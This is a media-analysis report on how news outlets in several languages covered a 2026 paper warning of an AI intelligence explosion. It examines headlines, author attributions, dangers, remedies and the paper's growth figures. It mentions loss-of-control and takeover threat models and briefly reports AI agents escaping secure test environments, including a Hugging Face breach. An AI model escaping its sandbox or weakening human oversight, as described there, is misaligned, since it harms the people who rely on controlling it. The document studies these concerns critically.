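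| enikos.gr, text | As soon as an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close | After an explosion begins |
| enikos.gr, headline | The window for action may close | Left open, though the headline has just mentioned an "intelligence explosion" |
| 董, text | Once the intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close with it | After an explosion begins |
| 董, headline | Humanity's window may already be short | Soon, whether or not an explosion has begun |

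The Greek text uses *molis*, which can mean either "once" or "as soon as", so the line sounds slightly more abrupt than the original. Enikos.gr introduces it with "And the warning is clear". The sentence is a clear warning, but it contains "may", and in the paper's conclusion it comes just after an acknowledgement that much remains uncertain.

董's headline departs furthest from the paper. In it, time is already running out, whereas Chan and colleagues tie the closing of the window to an event that has not happened. Axios's title for search engines and social media had made a similar change. Both headlines are more urgent than the articles beneath them, which keep the paper's condition. The paper gives some basis for urgency, since Chan and colleagues want preparations to start well before an explosion, but they do not estimate how much time is left.

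### Articles about Hinton that do not count

Hinton gave several other warnings that autumn, and foreign-language articles about them are easy to mistake for coverage of the paper. On 29 September, the day after enikos.gr's report, the Greek technology site Techmaniacs published an article by Koumpouras (2026), *Ο νονός της AI προειδοποιεί*. In the headline, the godfather of AI warns that an all-powerful system will lead to dangerous decisions.

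Parts of the article resemble the paper. The article's summary says that Hinton wants independent bodies to evaluate the safety of AI systems, and it mentions AI agents that escaped from secure test environments. But Hinton argues there that an advanced system might form its own intermediate goals and decide that it needs to limit human control. The summary also gives the opposing view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and says that Techmaniacs agrees with him. The date and Hinton's name match, but the summary mentions no co-authors, no automation of AI research and no intelligence explosion, so the article does not meet the rule.

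A Croatian article is harder to classify. On 18 October the newspaper *Jutarnji list* published Benčić (2026), *Čuveni nobelovac*, whose headline quotes Hinton as saying that AI could run us over faster than we think. The summary comes from an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight*, in which Hinton called a ten per cent risk of human extinction within ten years a not unreasonable estimate. That figure is not in the paper. However, the web page's keywords include Bengio, Pachocki, Horvitz and Clark, who all signed the paper with Hinton, so Benčić probably mentions the paper somewhere. But the keywords do not name or describe the paper itself, so on this evidence the article does not count.

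The only candidate in Hungarian is Szily (2026), *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót*, which the news site 444 published on 4 November. It reports that Hinton expects the first world-scale act of AI sabotage within 14 months, either a power cut or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. This does not count as coverage of the paper either, because it is a forecast about an attack, with a deadline that the paper does not set.

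## Whom the press presented as giving the warning

Most of the reports emphasized the most famous of the paper's 22 authors. Greek and Romanian reports attributed the warning to "godfathers" of AI, Axios to "pioneers" and Korean reports to eminent scholars, while two Chinese headlines mentioned only Hinton. Each description fairly describes some of the authors, but they give different impressions of the authors' independence and expertise.

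### The "godfathers of AI"

The press calls Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun the "godfathers of AI". The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. Journalists also use the nickname in the singular, usually for Hinton.

The label "godfather" does not reliably identify the paper's most decorated authors. Andrew Barto, listed third, ahead of Hinton, also has a Turing Award, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Barto is not usually called a godfather, and the Greek article does not mention Barto.

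LeCun did not sign the paper and disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about the dangers of AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview that *Fortune* published three days after the paper, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. LeCun blamed the breach of Hugging Face on bad engineering, saying that OpenAI's agents did what they were told and that the isolated environments meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". His remarks are about the incidents and warnings from company executives. They do not answer the paper's argument about automated research, and the reports of the paper do not quote him on it either.

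The plural "godfathers" can therefore mislead. Enikos.gr and Jucan both correctly write "two of" the godfathers in their opening sentences, but their headlines omit the number. The Romanian headline, which translates as "*the* godfathers of AI" are worried, is more misleading because *nașii* includes the definite article. A reader who knows that there are three godfathers would naturally count LeCun among them.

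### Pioneers, scholars and industry leaders

Axios called the authors "AI pioneers" in the page headline, "AI pioneers, executives" in the browser tab title, and "some of AI's top minds" in the description for search engines. In the article, Olson called them AI researchers and "policy leaders", a vague reference to those who work on policy. Olson named only Hinton, identified Pachocki, Horvitz and Clark by job title alone, and did not mention Bengio.

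Olson singles out Hinton's participation as noteworthy but adds that Hinton has warned about AI for years. By that measure, Pachocki's participation was bigger news, because he runs research at a company that is trying to automate research.

The Korean headline uses *seokhak*, a respectful word for people of great learning. The word suits Hinton and Bengio, whom 정 introduces by their university posts, but it suggests that the warning came from universities. 정 corrects this in the second paragraph by saying that researchers from major AI companies also took part and naming three of them.

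The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home) put the companies first in a short story on the morning of 29 September, based on a Bloomberg report. In its headline, *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026), more than 20 "industry leaders" sound the alarm and executives of Anthropic and OpenAI call for attention to AI's self-improvement. This makes the companies' involvement obvious, but it describes professors and policy researchers as industry leaders. In the first sentence, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft jointly urge policymakers to act, which sounds like a statement by four companies. Stan reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, but IT之家, Olson, enikos.gr, 정, 梦瑶 and 董 do not.

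| Report | Authors as described in the headline | Authors named in the article | Post given for Dawn Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, Axios | AI pioneers | Hinton | Song not mentioned |
| Stan, The Next Web | Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists | Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark, Horvitz, Song | Berkeley, then Meta |
| enikos.gr | "Godfathers" of AI | Hinton, Bengio, Clark, Pachocki | Song not mentioned |
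| 정, iNews24 | Eminent scholars | Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark, Song | Meta |
| IT之家 | More than 20 industry leaders; Anthropic and OpenAI executives | Clark, Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio | Song not named, but Meta listed among the companies |
| 梦瑶, QbitAI | Hinton | Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Pachocki | Song not mentioned |
| 董, Wallstreetcn | "AI godfather" Hinton | Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Pachocki, Horvitz, Clark, Song | Berkeley |

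### "Hinton's first RSI paper"

In these headlines, QbitAI and Wallstreetcn went further than other outlets in presenting the paper as Hinton's work alone. He is fifth in the author list, and in most sciences the people listed first did most of the work.

Both writers also say the paper has 22 authors and describe them as an all-star team, but they keep returning to Hinton. 梦瑶 later refers to "this paper of our Hinton's", and 董 introduces the authors as top scholars "represented by" Hinton. DeepTech's Chinese headline instead refers to 22 top scholars, with Hinton and Bengio as examples.

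None of the writers in the table names Alan Chan or Christoph Winter, the first two authors. They also leave out the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. The names were easy to find, since Chan and colleagues' summary on GovAI's website lists 12 of the authors, including these four.

These omissions affect how a reader judges the argument. The forecast depends largely on the returns to research effort, which is a question in the economics of innovation. Korinek has studied such questions directly, whereas Hinton's work on neural networks gives him no special authority on them. The proposals for reporting rules and emergency powers are closer to the work of Chan and Winter. A headline about a godfather or a pioneer may lead readers to trust the forecast because of what its most famous author achieved in another part of the subject.

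### Dawn Song's two posts

The paper lists only Dawn Song's post at Berkeley. *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Song also has a post at Meta, and Stan mentions both, with Berkeley first.

The Korean and Chinese writers each gave only one of Song's affiliations, and both were accurate. 정 introduces Song as a vice president at Meta, among the authors from AI companies, and later quotes Song's comment on monitoring AI agents, so Korean readers see an executive describing a problem in the industry. 董 lists Song at Berkeley, as an academic, and mentions no interest in the industry.

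IT之家 lists Meta among four companies in its first sentence, but none of the four authors it names works there, so a reader cannot tell why Meta is included. The likely explanation is Song, who has a second job at Meta and whom IT之家 does not name, since Bloomberg could have learned of that job as the *Journal* did. If so, IT之家 presented Meta as taking part in a joint appeal because one author also works there.

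Korinek also has a university post and a company post, but in that case the paper lists both. It is unclear why the paper lists only one for Song. Stan's solution is the best in the table, because a reader needs to know both posts to judge a proposal that would put companies such as Meta under closer supervision.

### Inside knowledge or self-interest

At least five of the authors, counting Song, had posts at companies that build AI. Some commentators in the autumn of 2026 believed such people were best placed to know about the dangers they warned of, while others saw their warnings as a sales pitch.

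One argument for listening to insiders is that Pachocki and Clark can watch research being automated inside their companies, while most professors have to rely on what the companies publish. Another is that people tend to believe a statement that could hurt the person making it, and a company that calls its product dangerous risks frightening off customers and inviting regulation.

Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an article for Britain's Channel 4 News, reports that Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning of the dangers of its own technology. Kennedy also calls the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "astonishing admissions". The article appeared just after Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and Kennedy remarks that the new investors cannot complain that nobody warned them. These investors bought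 shares despite the warnings, so the warnings may have harmed the company less than the argument from cost assumes.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and that it is time to challenge it. Such a story could serve the industry as advertising, because a system powerful enough to threaten humanity must also be worth a great deal of money. In early September, 杨宸 (Yang Chen, 2026) reported in *AI面临失控？*, an article for Wallstreetcn, that investors had put $50 million into Inherent and $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, two young companies working on self-improving AI, the technology the paper warns about.

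A warning could also help a company by shaping regulation. Large companies can afford audits and safety requirements that would put a small rival out of business, and a limit on how fast capabilities may rise could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. The paper's proposals are open to this suspicion, but they would also let outsiders inspect the leading companies and, if necessary, stop some of their work. A company that only wanted to exaggerate its progress would have little reason to invite auditors who could check its claims.

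LeCun is as scornful of the warnings as Ball but explains them differently. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and named effective altruism, a philosophical movement preoccupied with the dangers of AI. Amodei has denied being an adherent of the movement, and Anthropic says that its employees hold a range of views. LeCun called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere. LeCun also thinks that talk of AI killing everyone is bad for the industry, calling it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Even if he is right, a company could still have believed that the warnings would work as advertising. LeCun also has an interest in the matter, as the founder of a new AI company, AMI Labs.

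A common reply to the charge of self-interest is that people outside the companies say much the same. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that employs Mark Brakel, advises readers in an undated article on its website, *are we close to an intelligence explosion*, to take insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt" because companies gain from hype. It adds that Hinton and Bengio also expect superintelligence soon, perhaps within five years. Hinton no longer works for Google and does not speak for the industry. In November the Greek site Newpost reported his view that the technology giants know the risks but prefer money.

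There is also some evidence of concern beyond the famous names. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This makes it harder to dismiss the concern as an invention of a few companies. It is weaker evidence for the Hinton–Bengio paper's central claim, since a researcher can want a slowdown for many reasons and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely.

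### Warning while building

Some critics accepted the paper's warning but attacked the companies' conduct, objecting that people who believe the warning should not be working to bring the danger about. Independent Australia made this complaint in the headline of a September article, *AI giants sound alarm while racing towards superintelligence*. In November the Future of Life Institute directed it at Anthropic, the employer of Clark and Korinek, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

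Three weeks before the paper came out, 杨宸 had raised this problem about OpenAI, Pachocki's company. Pachocki had written that AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help, and that he hoped companies would voluntarily slow down until they had common safety standards. OpenAI, however, had announced that it aimed to build a truly automated AI researcher in less than two years. 杨宸 observed that this goal closely matched the development Pachocki was warning about, and expressed polite scepticism by calling his appeal to slow down "intriguing".

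Pachocki may have been sincere despite the contradiction. A company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals, and it is consistent for someone who believes this to keep building while asking governments to restrain everyone. That is roughly the paper's position. But the contradiction gives outsiders a reason to judge the companies by whether they accept restraints when governments propose them.

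Suspicion of the company authors also affects the paper's figures on how much research AI already does more than its estimates of the returns to research effort. The figures come from the companies, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The estimates rest on historical data, and anyone can dispute them regardless of who employs Clark or Pachocki.

In their news reports on the paper, Olson, 정, 梦瑶, 董, IT之家 and enikos.gr do not ask whether the authors employed by AI companies might have something to gain. All of them mention that at least one author works at such a company, so an attentive reader could have thought of the question. The omission is most surprising at Wallstreetcn, which had published 杨宸's remark about Pachocki a month before 董's article. 董 lists Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist but does not mention OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher.

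## The dangers and remedies the reports listed

The paper covers seven dangers that appear in the coverage: biological attacks that could cause pandemics, cyberattacks, job losses, loss of control, human extinction, conflict between states and the concentration of power. It also mentions benefits such as medical cures. None of the five reports in the table below includes all seven dangers and the benefits, and the journalists chose quite different items. In the table, "headline" includes the lines directly under it, and "nowhere" means that the item is missing from the writer's account of the paper.

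| Danger or benefit | Olson, Axios | enikos.gr | 정, iNews24 | DeepTech深科技 | 董, Wallstreetcn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks or pandemics | Body, as an earlier warning by Hinton | Summary box | Nowhere | Body | Body |
| Cyberattacks | Body, as an earlier warning by Hinton | Summary box | Nowhere | Body | Body |
| Job losses | Body, as an earlier warning by Hinton | Nowhere | Body, among the remedies | Body | Body |
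| Loss of control | Body, in connection with earlier incidents | Headline, summary box and body | Headline and body | Body | Headline and body |
| Extinction | Nowhere | Nowhere | Headline, as a "threat to humanity", and body | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Conflict between states | Nowhere | Summary box, as geopolitical instability | Body, among the remedies | Nowhere | Body |
| Concentrated power | Nowhere | Body | Nowhere | Body | Body |
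| Benefits | Nowhere | Nowhere | Body | Body | Nowhere |

In The Next Web, Stan reports that AI could outpace society's ability to adapt. Stan also covers loss of control, extinction and weaker checks on power, as well as earlier medical cures. Jucan's Romanian headline calls the explosion "dangerous" without naming a danger. 梦瑶 opens with the feedback loop and the idea of a year's progress in about five weeks, without mentioning a particular harm.

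Only the Korean headline suggests that human survival is at stake. The others present the intelligence explosion itself as the danger, and none mentions pandemics, cyberattacks or job losses. Someone who skimmed those headlines would learn that eminent people fear very fast AI progress, but not what it might do.

### Why speed matters to the list

None of these dangers requires an intelligence explosion. People could use AI to design a virus, or lose their jobs to it, even if progress continued at today's pace. Chan and colleagues' argument is mainly about the time left to respond.

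Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law on AI and set up an agency to enforce it. If AI progress became ten times as fast, the technology would advance as much in those two years as it now would in twenty. Even a law that suited the systems that existed when drafting began might be out of date by the time the agency opened.

Faster progress could also shift the balance of power by turning a modest lead into a decisive one. A company or state that is six months behind its rival today may be able to catch up. If progress were ten times faster, the same six months would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

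The risk of losing control depends less directly on speed, since oversight could weaken even if AI took over the research gradually. But faster progress raises the risk by giving people less time to notice a fault in a system before that system helps build its successor.

A bare list of catastrophes leaves all this out, and its readers might well conclude that the answer is better vaccines, stronger computer security and more generous unemployment benefits. These measures are sensible, and the paper recommends preparing for all three problems, but they do nothing about the acceleration that could cause them all at once. A list also makes the paper hard to tell apart from other warnings that autumn, such as Hinton's forecast of a power cut or payments failure caused by AI.

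### The Greek summary box

The box at the top of the Greek article has three points. The first is that AI systems would dramatically accelerate their own development. The second explains recursive self-improvement and mentions the threat to human control and the compression of years of progress into months. The third is that the authors call on governments to prepare, because an intelligence explosion carries risks such as "biological/cyber threats", loss of human control and geopolitical instability.

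enikos.gr mentions both the speed and the harms but does not explain how they are connected, for example why faster AI research would lead to biological threats. A reader could think the risks are side effects of very clever machines, or things the machines would do on purpose.

The article below the box explains the compression of progress and ends with the line about the closing window, so, unlike the box, it conveys that time could run out. But it mentions only two harms, the threat to human control and the erosion of checks on power, both in a quotation from the paper. A Greek reader would have to combine the box with the article to get close to the argument, and even then would not learn why defences might take longer than attacks.

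### The Korean "threat to humanity"

정's headline is the most alarming of the group, and the article's opening supports it with the 22 researchers' warning that an intelligence explosion could, in the worst case, lead to human extinction. In the paper, extinction is the last step in a chain that starts with weaker oversight, but 정 puts this most extreme outcome first and mentions it again near the end.

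정 keeps the qualification, with "in the worst case" in the opening and "most extremely" later on, but the article omits the paper's alternative to extinction, marginalisation, in which people survive but no longer have much say over their future. Stan mentions both extinction and marginalisation. Marginalisation is part of the same warning, though it is harder to picture and makes a weaker headline.

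The rest of the Korean article is calmer than its headline. 정 writes that the process could speed up drug development and scientific research, but that if it moves faster than people can respond, they may find AI hard to control. 정 thus keeps the link between speed and danger, but only for the loss of control. The article mentions job losses and conflict between states only as things governments should have emergency plans for, and it does not mention biological attacks or cyberattacks.

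Three short paragraphs on remedies follow. The line under the headline already calls for oversight before control is lost, so even readers who stopped there would know that the researchers wanted something done. The Greek headline mentions only a closing window "for action", without specifying what action.

### Speed without the harms, and both together

Olson keeps the connection missing from the Greek box by warning early in the article that governments would have little time to respond. But the article never describes the consequences they would have to respond to. It mentions job displacement, cyberattacks and biological weapons only in a sentence about what Hinton has discussed since leaving Google.

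Axios readers therefore learn that time may be short, but have to guess what for. Many probably assumed that the new paper was about Hinton's earlier concerns. That guess is largely right, since the paper covers all three, but it misses the dangers to the balance of power, which Hinton's co-authors discuss at length.

The two long Chinese reports best explain the link between speed and harm. DeepTech深科技 says in a subheading that society's time to react is also being compressed. The article explains that if AI advances in cycles of months or weeks, there is less time to evaluate it, regulate it and adjust institutions. It adds that defences take time because they depend on building infrastructure, making products and organising people.

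Both DeepTech and 董 repeat the paper's comparison of viruses and vaccines. It suits a news story because it shows that AI can help attackers and defenders equally and still leave the defenders behind. Both explain it in a few lines, so even a short report has room for the reasoning.

DeepTech writes that repeated rounds of improvement could widen a small technical lead and upset the balance between companies, states and public institutions. 董 adds the danger that a rival might act pre-emptively. Fear of falling behind could start a conflict before anyone has a decisive lead, so an intelligence explosion could endanger more than just those who fall behind.

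董's own summary under the headline is less careful than the article. In it, 董 warns that humanity will face a systemic loss of control unless regulators act before the computing-power bottleneck is overcome. The paper ties its warning to the start of an intelligence explosion, which might or might not depend on more computing power. The summary also presents one of several possible dangers as the only result of doing nothing.

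### The missing benefits

Olson, enikos.gr and 董 do not mention any benefits. This hardly distorts the paper's tone, but it leaves out a reason not to slow research down. If faster research brings both cures and dangers sooner, slowing it delays the cures, and some people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to treat.

The paper's authors think that preparing is worthwhile anyway, and readers may well agree. But if a report leaves out the benefits, it is hard to see why anyone would object to a slowdown except for profit or national rivalry. DeepTech mentions medicines and new materials before the risks, and even the single sentence on benefits in 정's article shows that there is a trade-off.

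### Which remedies survived

Chan and colleagues' summary on GovAI's website lists more than a dozen measures. The next table shows how seven of them appear in the four reports that describe remedies in any detail.

| Remedy | Olson | 정 | DeepTech深科技 | 董 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by companies | Yes, on incidents | Yes, on how far AI has automated research | Yes, on the extent and pace of automation | Yes, on automation, the pace of progress, oversight and incidents |
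| Auditors inside companies | Independent evaluators, with no mention of working inside | Yes | Third-party audits, with no mention of working inside | Yes |
| Safety requirements | Yes, for testing powerful systems | Yes | Safety evaluations only | Yes, as conditions for expanding automated research |
| Speed limit on capabilities | No | No | No | No |
| Option to pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| International agreements | No | No | No | Yes |
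| Emergency plans | Only as "more preparation" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Company reporting is the only measure that all four reports include in a specific form. It is easy to explain and resembles rules that already apply to banks and drug makers. The reporting in Olson's list covers only incidents, so a government would learn what had already gone wrong. If companies also reported how much research AI does, the government could detect an acceleration before anything went wrong. Olson does mention the wider aim of "greater government visibility" in the sentence before the list.

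董 gives the fullest account of this proposal and explains that it is needed because existing reporting rules either do not properly cover AI that companies use in their own research or do not specify which indicators to report. None of the four mentions that Chan and colleagues would also have companies disclose how they allocate research spending and whether they let AI systems make high-stakes research decisions.

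The Korean and Wallstreetcn reports both list stationing supervisors inside the companies as a remedy, which 董 compares to nuclear regulation. DeepTech lists "third-party audits", a weaker measure because an auditor who visits occasionally sees mostly what the company has prepared. A resident supervisor could watch systems at work before the public knows they exist.

None of the four reports includes the speed limit on capabilities, although it addresses the paper's central danger most directly. Olson comes closest, with "ways to pause or slow" the acceleration, and 정 mentions scaling development down as well as suspending it. Neither describes a standing limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period.

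A speed limit of that kind would apply all the time, so it would depend less than a pause on anyone spotting the danger. Someone has to call a pause, and if events move quickly they may do so too late. The speed limit would be harder to enforce, however, because regulators would need a reliable measure of capability and companies would have reasons to score low on it. Journalists may have left the limit out because it is hard to explain in a sentence, or because "pause" was already the familiar word in that autumn's debate.

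정 and DeepTech give different conditions for the pause. In 정's Korean article, authorities could reduce or suspend development when a company fails to meet safety standards. DeepTech's article mentions a pause only for serious abnormalities. 董's list is the most detailed of the four and includes isolated environments, monitoring of data centres and procedures for responding to incidents, but it does not mention a pause.

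董 is also the only one to report the proposal for international agreements, presenting them as a way to prevent a destabilising arms race. Such agreements would address the most obvious objection to the other remedies, that if one country slows its companies down, companies elsewhere may overtake them. Axios, iNews24 and DeepTech reported only domestic rules, which their readers could reasonably have dismissed as futile.

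All four lists omit the proposals to ensure that AI follows the law and to help citizens contest unlawful uses of it, which are the main protections against the abuse of concentrated power. DeepTech and 董 both describe that danger but offer almost no remedy except more government supervision.

This selection makes the paper seem more favourable to state power than it is. Most of the measures the reports mentioned give governments more information and more power over companies, but the paper's authors also worry about what a government might do with such powers. A sceptical reader could raise that worry as an objection without knowing that the authors share it.

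The Greek article, on enikos.gr, reports that governments must prepare but lists no specific remedies, so it gives readers less to support or oppose than any other report compared here. *The Guardian*'s original may have contained more.

### What experiments show about readers

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, more than two years before the Hinton–Bengio paper, so they did not test the effects of its coverage.

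The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. No one took part twice.

Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential risks, meaning catastrophes that threaten all of humanity. Another read about immediate risks, and the third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in the answers would come from the subject and not the writing.

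They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Participants, including those who had just read about the end of humanity, thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were much more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally serious.

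The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance.

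If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Most of them did not:

| Rating of immediate risks after catastrophe headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, five-point scale | Up 0.18 (first experiment) | Up 0.12, not significant after adjustment |
| Their likelihood, ten-point scale | Up 0.36, not significant after adjustment (second experiment) | Up 0.07, not significant |
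| Their seriousness, ten-point scale | Down 0.42, just short of significance after adjustment (second experiment) | Up 0.11, not significant |

The drop of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that ground alone. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop, which is a better reason for doubt. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a fair reading of mixed results.

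The effect was clearest on the question about capability, which asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. This wording is ambiguous, because someone might think AI capable of causing a catastrophe but very unlikely to do so. The researchers recognised this after the first experiment and added separate questions. The rise of about a quarter of a point therefore shows that the headlines made AI seem more dangerous, but not necessarily that readers came to expect a disaster.

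The experiments also measured the opinions of individual readers, while the critics are partly concerned with institutions. A newspaper that covers extinction risk has less space to cover biased software, and a government may likewise move staff and money from one problem to the other. Either could happen without any reader becoming less worried about present harms.

With those limits, the results suggest that a headline like 정's would make AI seem somewhat more dangerous but would not stop readers worrying about their jobs. They apply less well to Korean readers than to American ones, and they don't show whether readers in any country understand the connection between speed and harm. To find that out, researchers would have to give some people a list of dangers and others the same list with the reasoning, then ask both groups which remedies they preferred.

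The division between existential and immediate risks also fits the paper badly, because its listed dangers include job losses and cyberattacks, which are already problems. Participants in all three experiments were more concerned about harms of this kind than about extinction, so the short reports that left them out may have omitted the part of the argument that readers were most ready to take seriously.

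## How the reports handled figures and uncertainty

Some of the paper's figures are measurements that AI companies made of their own work in 2025 and 2026. Others are projections of what might happen as AI takes over the research, and these depend on assumptions that take too long to explain in a short news story. Journalists mostly reported the measurements correctly but had more trouble with the projections, especially the claim that a year of progress could take five weeks.

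### Code and research work at Anthropic

AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues took this figure from a June report that Jack Clark, another of the paper's authors, wrote with a colleague at Anthropic. It measures how much of the code AI writes, not how much faster research goes. If an engineer spends most of a week deciding what to test and an hour writing the code, having AI write the code saves only that hour.

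정 and 董 both report the rise with the correct dates. 정 states it as a fact about Anthropic, while 董 says it comes from the company's internal data. Olson gives no percentages and writes only that AI is automating "a sizable proportion of engineering tasks". Few writers treated the number as something a company might want people to believe. Salvaggio (2026) did, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. Salvaggio writes that Anthropic "claimed" the 80 per cent and mentions that the company was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

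Anthropic also measured how much research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The paper gives no comparable percentage for OpenAI or Google, only the companies' descriptions of how widely they use AI.

정 keeps the point about supervision. 董 keeps it in the body of the article, but the summary under the headline omits both the supervision and Anthropic's name, so the rise from 1 to 26 per cent looks like a figure for the whole industry. 董 also writes that the share is growing in geometric progression. Two measurements are not enough to establish that, and the share could not grow that way for long, since even a fourfold rise from 26 per cent would take it past 100.

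### A workforce of millions

The claim that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers comes from a calculation in the paper's supplementary materials. AI systems produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The authors allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The main text uses the bottom of that range when it says "at least millions".

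The estimate assumes expert-level ability and running costs like today's. It also appears to assume that OpenAI uses all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

董 gives the conditions on ability and running costs. Olson mentions expert-level ability but not running costs, and writes that such a workforce "will be possible". 梦瑶 writes that a laboratory could in theory jump from several thousand people to millions of researchers. The phrase "in theory" signals uncertainty but does not specify its source.

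The paper also estimates that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, this workforce would grow 100-fold "over months or years". The population of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate is based on the price of running a model of a given ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, a 100-fold expansion would take between eight months and two years. The actual time would be longer, because cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price.

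### Months-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. In their notes, they trace this to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

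The forecast depends heavily on which of these trends continues. Suppose AI could manage 16-hour tasks in September 2026. If the time horizon doubled every three months, it would reach about 2,000 hours by June 2028, roughly a year of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only 128 hours, or about three weeks.

The measure itself also has problems. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours at most, and that METR warns against using the current version to estimate anything longer. A project lasting several months is far outside that range. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and a system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

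정 writes that the researchers believe AI could automate most complex, months-long projects within two years. The date is about right, since two years from publication would be September 2028. 정 also keeps "could" and makes the prediction depend on present trends continuing, but turns the paper's "some tentative extrapolations" into the considered view of 22 researchers. In their summary on GovAI's website, Chan and colleagues are careful to attribute a similar forecast to "some experts".

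### A year in five weeks

The figure of five weeks appears in the headlines of both DeepTech深科技 and 董. It comes from the paper's growth model, in which the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to A^(λ−β) once AI does all the research. Here λ stands for the effect of extra labour and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Averaging the central estimates for three subfields of AI research, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a difference of 0.39. They then calculate as follows:

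1. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only about 76 per cent as long.
2. To make the growth rate ten times higher, *A* must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. The authors round this up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements need to double the efficiency of training.
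4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.
5. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress takes 52/10 weeks, or 5.2 weeks.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 17 months start when AI has taken over all the research, so the calculation gives no date for a five-week year.

The model also assumes that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, stay at their estimated level throughout, and that no other bottleneck appears. It leaves out limits on computing power and data. It assumes that doubling the quality of software doubles the effective number of researchers. That is reasonable if better software means cheaper copies of the same system, but the authors call it "potentially questionable" if it means more capable systems. "Progress" here means better AI software, so five weeks of it would not necessarily bring a year's worth of new medicines.

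The central estimates of r for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9. If β stays at 1.01, progress takes about 31 months to become ten times faster with an r of 1.2, and about nine months with an r of 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals are wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would never become ten times faster.

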